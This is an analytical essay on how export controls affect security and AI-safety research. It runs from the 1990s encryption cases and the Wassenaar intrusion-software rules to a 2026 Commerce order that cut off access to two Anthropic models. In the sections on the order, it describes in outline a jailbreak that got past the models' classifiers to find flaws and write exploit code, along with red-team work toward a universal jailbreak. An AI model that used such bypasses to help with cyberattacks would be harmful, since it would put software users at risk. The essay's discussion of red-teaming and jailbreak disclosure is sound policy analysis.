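In late 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. The change helped researchers very little, because Commerce denied encryption the exemptions it normally gave to software that was publicly available, came from fundamental research or was already on sale abroad. Posting code on the internet counted as an export unless the author prevented foreigners from accessing it. Commerce had 90 days to decide on a licence application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Courts could not review a refusal.

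Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were on the export control list. He could send a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code abroad, but he would need a licence to send an electronic copy, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). He also worried that he might have to turn foreign students away from his class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. In 1997 supporters of the encryption program PGP used the exemption for print to export its source code as books, which volunteers in Europe scanned to rebuild the program.

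A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein in May 1999. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system was a prior restraint (censorship before publication) that lacked clear criteria and firm deadlines. It also found that some people in the field had begun to censor themselves for fear of harming future licence applications. But the ruling never took effect, because the court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion.

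The Commerce Department's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued by its Bureau of Export Administration, allowed exports of any encryption product to private users after what the law firm Reed Smith (2000) describes as a one-time review. It also let programmers export publicly available source code without a licence if they charged no fee or royalty for its use. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, though it added that national security could outweigh that protection. It sent Junger's case back to a lower court to consider the new rules. Bernstein went on arguing that the rules were too burdensome until his case ended in July 2003, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

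The agency made the correction more than seven years after Bernstein's first request, under pressure from the courts but without a final judgment against it. In the meantime, the controls sometimes covered prose too. The State Department claimed control of Bernstein's paper until June 1995, and after that it still restricted his plain-English instructions for programming the cipher. From late 1996, Commerce's rules exempted printed code, though the government reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan. Researchers who obeyed the rules did not post working programs on the internet, where colleagues could most easily have tested them.

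### The exclusion for published material

The exemption for published material, which Commerce withheld from encryption, protects most other research. The current federal regulation, the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, excludes unclassified technology and software from the Export Administration Regulations once they are "published". Berkeley Lab's *Publicly Available* explains that this means available to the public without restrictions on passing them on, for example in a library, at an open conference or online. The exclusion also lets an author send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal editors or conference organisers before publication, according to the rule's text on the Bureau of Industry and Security website, provided the author intends to make the material public if it is accepted.

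A safety researcher can therefore present a paper on jailbreaks at an open conference in Singapore without asking Commerce for permission. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download can rely on the same exclusion, but one that keeps its weights private cannot. As a result, a company that releases its weights publicly may have fewer duties under these rules than one that shares them with a single trusted evaluator abroad. Similarly, a researcher who reports a dangerous technique only to the developer has not published it, and so gets less protection than for publishing it, even though reporting it privately is more careful.

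The exclusion is only a regulation, so Commerce can narrow it, as it already has for some encryption software and certain files used to make firearms. If Commerce did the same for model weights, a developer could bring a First Amendment challenge. But Bernstein's argument might not apply, because he wrote source code for people to read, and nobody can read a model's weights as text. Weights are more like object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, and the Ninth Circuit expressly did not rule on object code. A developer could reply that scientists learn from published weights by experimenting on them.

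### The control on intrusion software

The second dispute began with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (41 at the time) that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control and apply them through their own laws. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and campaigners reported that European and American companies had supplied surveillance systems to governments in the Middle East and North Africa. Some of those governments had used the systems in connection with torture and arbitrary arrests, according to Bromley's *Human rights, the European Union and dual-use export controls*. In December 2013 Wassenaar added a control on "intrusion software", but justified it on grounds of international security because it had no clear mandate on human rights.

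*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) sets out the Arrangement's entry on intrusion software. The entry defines this as software specially designed to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that it runs instructions from outside. The entry controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with such software, and the "technology" for developing it, but did not directly control the software itself. In theory, researchers could go on exchanging samples of malicious code, while a company that sold a spying platform would need a licence.

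Bratus and colleagues objected that the definition described common techniques. For example, Microsoft's Detours library, which changes how a program runs so that engineers can monitor or repair it, would fit the definition. The entry also covered tools that automatically generate exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in), which researchers needed to exchange. Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling software that secretly sends a user's data elsewhere, because surveillance depends on that step.

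The American draft rule, published in the Federal Register as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), alarmed researchers further. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada and treated "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as controlled technology. The Commerce Department would by default have refused a licence for any item with a "zero-day" capability, the ability to exploit a flaw the software's maker does not know about.

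Commerce consulted the public on the rule and received almost 300 comments, although the law did not require consultation because the rule concerned military and foreign affairs. Vann H. Van Diepen, a State Department official who defended the control before Congress, called the consultation an "uncommon step" and conceded that the draft had "missed the mark" (*Statement of Vann H. Van Diepen*, 2016).

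### Predicted and documented effects

The software company VMware gave the most detailed prediction. In *Testimony for the Record*, Mulholland (2016) described a researcher in Poland who worked for a Dutch company and had found a serious flaw in VMware's products. The managers handling the case were in the United States and Canada, the engineers who wrote the fix were in India, and several members of the American team were foreign nationals. Mulholland counted separate licences for Poland to the Netherlands, Poland to the United States, the Netherlands to the United States, and the United States to India, plus several for staff inside the United States. He argued that the researcher would probably have given up and the flaw would have remained unfixed. According to ExecutiveGov, a Homeland Security official told the same hearing that licensing could take weeks.

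But the report reached VMware in 2015, when the control was already part of EU law. EU law lets most dual-use items move between member states without a licence, and a general authorisation covers most exports to the United States. Mulholland's count was therefore probably too high for the European part of the journey. This may be why Van Diepen could say that other members had applied the control for over a year "without apparent controversy". The American part of the prediction was more plausible, because the draft offered almost no exceptions.

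Some researchers did change their behaviour. In 2015 HP withdrew from Mobile Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Japan where it bought the flaws that contestants demonstrated and immediately reported them to the manufacturers. An HP manager told the security news site Threatpost that the company had found no clear way to get licences as fast as the contest required. The contest was back in Tokyo by October 2017, after HP had sold the business that ran it, and *Welcome to Mobile Pwn2Own 2017* (Childs, 2017) reported more than $500,000 in prizes. Wassenaar members changed the text two months later, so the exemptions cannot explain the contest's return.

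Grant Wilcox, a British student, removed several pages of exploits from his dissertation on bypassing a Microsoft security tool. He gave the Wassenaar control as one reason, but his university's ethics board had also forbidden him to release the code, according to another Threatpost report. The export rules allowed him to publish the exploits openly, but sending them privately to an expert abroad for advice might have broken the rules, and he decided against it.

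### Four years to an exemption

In 2016 the United States asked Wassenaar to remove the control on technology for developing intrusion software, according to a letter quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2016). But changes need consensus and other members resisted, so that year's talks produced only minor adjustments.

In December 2017, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They also narrowed the control on hardware and software to focus on "command and control" tools. Grooten (2017) reported the change in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* and thought that digital weapons belonged on the list, so the security profession did not uniformly oppose the control.

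Commerce took almost four more years to issue its own version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021). This rule lets exporters send controlled hacking tools to most countries without applying for a licence. They still need to apply for exports to heavily sanctioned countries, for many uses by governments on Commerce's lists of concern, and for exports to anyone they have reason to know will break into a system without its owner's consent. The rule also restricts exports to private users in countries such as China and Russia, except for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

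The rule took effect in March 2022, and Commerce finalised it that May after receiving only 12 comments. Some researchers still objected (Federal Register, 2022). One commenter said that exporters would have to check whether a foreign researcher had government ties before talking to them. Commerce agreed that they sometimes would, and kept the requirement. Others wanted the exemptions to cover exploits shared for study rather than to repair a particular flaw. Commerce replied that the rule did not control many of the activities they mentioned, and promised guidance.

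The 2015 draft never took effect, so American researchers never needed licences under it. The long delay did more damage to the control's original purpose, because the United States had no dedicated control on spying platforms for more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision, although its encryption rules covered some of them.

### Delay, leverage and knowledge of buyers

Export controls can be worthwhile even if a technology eventually spreads. Delaying strong encryption may have let American intelligence read foreign messages for several more years, but the evidence is mostly secret, so outsiders cannot judge how much it gained. The harm to security is easier to see. To satisfy the old rules, companies had built products with weak "export-grade" keys. In March 2015, 15 years after the Commerce Department had relaxed the rules, researchers showed that attackers could still force many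 browsers and websites to use these keys.

Licensing also gives a government leverage over sellers. In 2016 Italy revoked the global export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to governments. The company would need separate approval for sales to 46 countries, many of them accused of human rights abuses, according to *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016). Italy already had this power but used it only after the company's sales to authoritarian states became a scandal. Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* notes that the decision followed a hack of the company's systems, which had exposed those sales.

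Sellers can also avoid the controls by moving to a country outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, though most companies appear to have accepted the rules. The exploit dealer VUPEN announced that it was moving from France to Singapore, and Bromley cites reports that the Gamma Group moved its intrusion software work to non-member countries. Dragos Ruiu, who organised the conferences that hosted Pwn2Own, told Threatpost that the control "stops the good guys" and does nothing to the bad ones, but Hacking Team's loss of its licence is evidence against the second claim.

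Officials also learn from license applications who is buying what. This is valuable for spyware, since the buyers are usually secretive, but disclosure is more awkward for defensive researchers. The 2015 draft let Commerce demand source code, so a researcher might have had to show an unpatched flaw to a government whose own agencies break into computers.

### The comparison with a hosted model

A hosted model that finds software flaws poses the same problem as the tools Bratus and colleagues described, because attackers and defenders want it for the same ability. An evaluator in London who discovers a jailbreak may need to send working prompts to the American developer, much as the Polish researcher sent exploit code to VMware. The developer's security team may also include foreign nationals. The 2017 exemptions apply to technology under particular entries on the control list, so a separate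 control on models would not include them unless officials added them again.

Export controls can work far better on a hosted AI model than they did on PGP, because a researcher with API access has no copy of the model and the developer can cut off that access at once. Bernstein had his own encryption program and could have posted it online in minutes, after which no official could have taken it back. The API researcher also has fewer defences against a control. Only the developer can publish the weights, and a researcher who wants to use a company's service has a weaker free speech claim than one who wants to publish their own work.

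Officials also have to decide what counts as the export. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* that export rules developed around separate transfers of identifiable items, whereas a hosted model answers requests continuously. The export might be the weights, each answer or the capability itself. Whether a foreigner's API access inside the United States is a deemed export became a practical question in June 2026.

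Hoefer distinguishes between controlling only models that add to what adversaries can already get and controlling any model with a sensitive capability. The 1996 encryption rules took the broader approach, applying even to software already available abroad. Hoefer takes the case for it seriously because "you can't un-export a capability" and a government that waits for proof may act too late. This argument is more persuasive for a leading model's unpublished weights than it was for encryption software, which capable programmers abroad could write themselves.

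Researchers would also have less time to get a bad rule corrected. Wassenaar members took four years to exempt vulnerability reports, and a frontier model may be obsolete much sooner than that. In 2015 researchers could read the draft rule and object before it took effect. If Commerce controls a model through a private "is informed" letter, outside researchers may learn of the rule only when they lose access.

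## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter that required a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Within hours, the company switched both off for everyone. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the letter was the first American export control to take a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, away from its users. The controls lasted 18 days, and Commerce has said little publicly about why it imposed them.

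### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

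Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed the letter, which arrived that Friday at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. As quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, it required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions. Export rules generally treat anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign. The order therefore applied to a developer in Toronto, an engineer in San Francisco on a work visa, and Anthropic's foreign staff.

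Lutnick had not forbidden Americans to use the models. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address gives a rough location but does not show citizenship, and an American business customer would have had to lock out its own foreign employees. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that shutting the models down completely may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, though the threat of prosecution would be enough to explain the shutdown.

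Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26, after two weeks of talks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Everyone else still needed a licence, and the controls on Fable 5 did not change. Lutnick reserved the right to alter the list "at any time". Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, therefore returned first. This makes sense if officials were worried about who was using the models and could name the users they trusted.

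A third letter, on June 30, withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Lutnick relied on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce can bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic doesn't meet its commitments or if circumstances change.

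In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced commitments of its own that go further. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised government evaluators expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, help from its engineers, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. It also promised to notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks.

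Export law gives the Commerce Department no general power to demand pre-release tests from a developer. Commerce got them from Anthropic by using a licence requirement as leverage when the company had just filed confidentially for an initial public offering. It also got what amounted to a recall, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission probably could not have ordered for a hosted model.

### Two accounts of the bypass

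The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Accounts differ on how serious the workaround was and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, has given the fullest version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) relates in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. By his account, a partner that both sides trusted had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, the company refused, and officials reluctantly turned to export controls. If this is accurate, the officials wanted the model withdrawn before they had settled on a legal basis for doing so.

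Anthropic says the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and previously known, and complained that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic later added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

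That comparison is the most specific evidence either side has offered, although it comes from the company under the order. If it is right, foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 could use a Chinese model to get everything described in the Amazon report. The order would then fail the narrower of Hoefer's two tests for export control, which is whether a model adds to what adversaries already have.

But the comparison covers only the flaws in that report, and an official might reasonably have worried about what a better technique would unlock. The Stack reports that, four days earlier, the red team lead at the UK's AI Security Institute had said its staff had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement on June 12 that no tester had yet found one.

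The fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That reported view is in tension with the order, because when a congresswoman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, in July whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he named CAISI.

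S&P Global (2026) reports that, at a House budget hearing, Kessler would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He did not give the evaluation's findings.

### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick's first authority was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows Commerce to place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The statute lists telling a single company that it needs a licence as one such control, so the letter's form was permissible. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Commerce had never before used the provision against a commercially available AI model.

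Section 4817(b)(1) applies only to technologies that the government has already identified under the preceding subsection, which requires a process involving several departments and a period for public comment. Kessler told Congress that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review and needed none, because "is informed" letters do not require the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application does. That may be right about letters in general, but it doesn't show that anyone had identified Fable 5, or models like it, as an emerging technology as the statute requires.

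The second authority was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. It lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be put to a "military-intelligence end use" or reach a "military-intelligence end user". The rule is tied to a list of countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence. But the law firm says that using this rule to impose a licence requirement covering every foreign person is unprecedented.

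Commerce normally uses such letters more narrowly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes regular letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about sales to particular Chinese buyers that may be involved in weapons programmes. A rule on military intelligence might support a ban on serving a company linked to the Chinese army. It is much harder to see how it supports a ban on serving foreign civilians with no military ties, unless the argument is that Anthropic could not tell them apart from military-linked customers. According to published accounts of the letter, Lutnick did not make that argument in it.

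### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Even if Commerce could control the models, it had to show that letting someone use one counts as exporting it. Export rules cover sending an item out of the country and "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

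A customer who sends Fable 5 a prompt gets back text. The weights stay on Anthropic's computers, and the customer never sees them, the model's architecture or its source code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, concludes that calling this a release is "a considerable stretch". It relies on a 2016 Commerce Department rule, which explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing.

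Commerce had also said, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely on a cloud provider's machines is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the industry has relied heavily on these opinions and that they were still on the Bureau's website in June. Advisory opinions do not bind Commerce as a statute would, and it could argue that a model that writes new exploit code is unlike the cloud software of 2014, but it had not told anyone that its position had changed.

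Congress appears to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Michael Lawler, the bill's Republican sponsor, told colleagues that existing controls on physical exports do not apply to remote access (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The bill is evidence that its supporters think Commerce lacks this power, though courts give limited weight to what one chamber of a later Congress believed.

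Commerce's best reply is probably that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival developer sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, a model's answer should not count as a release merely because it could be used for distillation.

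The comparison works well for a customer who asks a few hundred questions, but is less convincing for one who asks ten million to copy the model. A rule could target the second kind of customer, but the June order did not distinguish between the two.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have escaped the rules through the exclusion for published material, because people worldwide were using Fable 5. This seems to be its weakest argument, since customers had received only the model's answers and nobody outside Anthropic had received the model itself.

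### Controlling the answers

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the government's authority "facially plausible". He reached that view by separating three things Commerce might have been controlling: the model's weights, access to the running model, and the content of its answers. The weights fit the rules best because they are the technology itself, but a control on them reaches only the people who handle them, such as foreign engineers at Anthropic. Access to the running model fits worst, for the reasons the Harvard essay gives.

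The argument about answers starts from the rules' definition of "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of something they control. The control list includes systems for operating intrusion software. If Fable 5 explains to a customer in another country how to build such a system, the explanation might be controlled technology. Anthropic would certainly have released it, because the customer can read it.

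This avoids the problem of release, but it doesn't obviously justify banning all use. Most of what Fable 5 writes has nothing to do with controlled items, so a ban on every foreign prompt makes sense only as a precaution in case the filters miss dangerous answers. The legal question then depends on the facts about the bypass, which, as Rozenshtein says, the two sides dispute.

Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess at its reasoning, whereas the Harvard essay could draw on the text. Lutnick had imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves, without mentioning their answers or naming any controlled item that the models could help someone develop, so the letter does not rely on the best argument for it. Answers that nobody has yet asked for might also count only as "potential access". Both authors doubt that using a hosted model is by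 itself an export.

If Commerce ever openly adopted a control on models' answers, Anthropic would probably not be the only company affected. In the Law Reform Institute's test, models from four American developers produced information that arms-export rules probably cover. Such a control might still be better for security researchers than one on whole models, because the 2017 exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response could apply to answers that counted as intrusion-software technology. The June letter contained no similar exemptions.

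Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead set out technical criteria for dangerous models and publish them under 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for items that officials have not yet classified. Developers would then at least know which models the control covered. Sanctions law was another possibility, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. However, the statute behind most sanctions protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

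### Legion LegalTech's suit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion's product depended on Anthropic's models, and its development team included Canadians working from Canada. The company asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

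According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded Commerce's authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials. The claim about authority mattered because the Export Control Reform Act largely exempts Commerce from the Administrative Procedure Act, which people usually use to challenge an agency's decisions as arbitrary or badly reasoned. Legion therefore had to show that Commerce had no authority to issue the order, which is harder than showing that it acted carelessly.

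Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and no ruling on whether it was lawful has been reported. The withdrawal gave Legion back what it had lost and removed the order it wanted the judge to strike down. Courts sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and too brief to litigate. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, which would help Legion argue that the dispute is likely to recur, but the government would still have a strong case for dismissal.

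Officials have treated the power as intact. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer cooperate with the voluntary testing scheme under Executive Order 14409. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy in private letters to individual companies. An agency that can withdraw a disputed order before a judge rules can keep threatening to issue such orders without having to defend its reading of "export" in court.

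### Researchers who lost access

Anthropic's foreign employees were the first researchers affected. They had no exemption until June 26, and then only for Mythos 5. Rozenshtein pointed out that the order might exclude some of the people Anthropic needed to fix the fault that worried the government. It is unclear how far this happened. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within 18 days, so the order did not prevent the fix, but may have slowed it.

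The best-documented loss was at the UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models when its access ended, according to The Next Web. Before the launch, the institute had been one of several groups that together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards. The order cut off a friendly government's testers just as they were making progress on a much more serious jailbreak than the one in Anthropic's account of the Amazon report. Anthropic described the organisations approved on June 26 as American, so the partial exemption would not have helped the institute.

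Security researchers in companies and universities also lost the models. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Baran puts the number of objectors at over 100 and says they complained of interference with legitimate defensive research. The objections are good evidence that people in the field thought the restrictions did harm, but they do not establish how many flaws went unfixed. Researchers could still use older models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

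Researchers could do very little to get access themselves under the order. Lutnick had made Anthropic the applicant, so an evaluator abroad needed the company to apply for a licence on their behalf. The law did not stop American evaluators from using the models, so they had no licence to apply for, but they lost access anyway when Anthropic shut everything down. The exclusion for published material helped neither group, because it gives no right to use a model.

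The episode might also make people slower to report jailbreaks. Amazon's researchers found a weakness, and within days no customer could use the product. An outside tester who depends on a model for other work, or on its developer for access, would have reason to hesitate before telling an official about a similar finding. There is no evidence yet that anyone has withheld one, and Anthropic has since opened a programme through which researchers can submit Fable 5 jailbreaks directly to it. It has also proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easily others could find it. A shared scale like this would have given both sides more specific criteria to argue over in June.

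British testers had a further setback on September 1, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the AI Security Institute. No export controls were in force at the time. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* attributes the news to the *Financial Times*. Comparable American organisations did get access, and British officials feared that US developers were becoming protectionist. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first major model kept from the institute before launch, and Anthropic has not publicly explained why. The June order may have made the company wary of foreign testers, but nothing on the record links the two events.

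Deemed-export rules can hinder testing even without a special order, especially in biosecurity. The control list covers technology for developing or producing certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. To find out whether a model could help someone make one, a developer needs specialists to compare the model's most detailed answers with laboratory practice. The rules do not cover material from published papers, but evaluations are most informative when they go beyond that material.

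Suppose the developer hires two virologists in California, one British and one Brazilian, neither of whom is a permanent resident. If an answer contains controlled technology, the developer may need a licence to show it to the Brazilian but probably not to the British virologist. This is because the United States applies lighter rules to its partners in the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons. A cautious developer can avoid the problem by hiring only Americans, but then it has fewer experts to choose from. The rules could stop or delay a biosecurity evaluation, but it is much less clear how often they have done so.

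### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Some observers suspected that the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular. In February 2026 the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in Northern California called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that it was unlawful retaliation. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The designation concerned what the military and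 its suppliers could buy, and the public could still use Claude. Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, did link the two disputes, celebrating the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But his department did not issue the order, and Commerce lifted it in less than three weeks. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers as companies, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", as Steptoe quotes him.

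### The rules on weights and chips

While Commerce was stretching its rules to cover access, those rules already included a control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last week, put the unpublished weights of certain advanced models on the control list for the first time. It also required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it.

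Accounts of what happened next differ. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office. The Harvard essay dates the rescission to May 2025, and Reddie describes the entry on weights as still in place but not enforced. Reddie's description was correct as of June 2026. Commerce had announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. But it did not publish the regulation needed to remove the rule. The lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt describe the confusion this caused in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until Commerce had submitted it to Congress.

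Commerce rescinded the rule in November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the rule "has never been enforced". The control on weights had been law for 22 months. Enforcing it in June would not have cut off Fable 5's customers, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers. The control list now has no entry specifically for model weights, although broader provisions such as the one on military intelligence can still cover them.

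The November rule restricts access to computing power, though it is sometimes described as a control on remote access to AI. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips have been renting time on them in other countries' data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure for chips, or roughly the capacity of 750 Nvidia H100s. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use,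 are exempt.

In this rule, Commerce attached the licence to the chip, a physical object that somebody ships, and made licensing depend on what the buyer will do with it. This is a much more familiar use of export law than the June letter. Commerce also did not have to claim that renting a chip is an export, a question the Remote Access Security Act would settle. It published the rule and is taking comments until January 19, 2027, although it put the rule into effect first.

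A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. None of this restricts the use of a finished model. A safety researcher in São Paulo may find it harder to get chips for their own experiments, but needs no licence under the November rule to send prompts to Claude.

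## China's draft export controls on model weights

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding the weights of the country's most capable models to China's export control list. The United States removed model weights from its own list a month later. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest models that anyone can download, so the rule matters to safety researchers outside China.

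### A draft list and a duty already in force

The Ministry of Commerce's announcement (商务部, 2026) contains both a proposal and an order. The proposal would add 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The public could comment until November 15.

The order took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the Commerce Ministry before it exports any of the 40 technologies. Exports already under way must also be registered. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can also demand registration in other cases by sending a notice, much as the US Commerce Department can with an "is informed" letter. The company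 must name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price.

The announcement does not require companies to wait for approval once they have registered. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said registration was meant to show officials what companies wanted to export and to guard against risks. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

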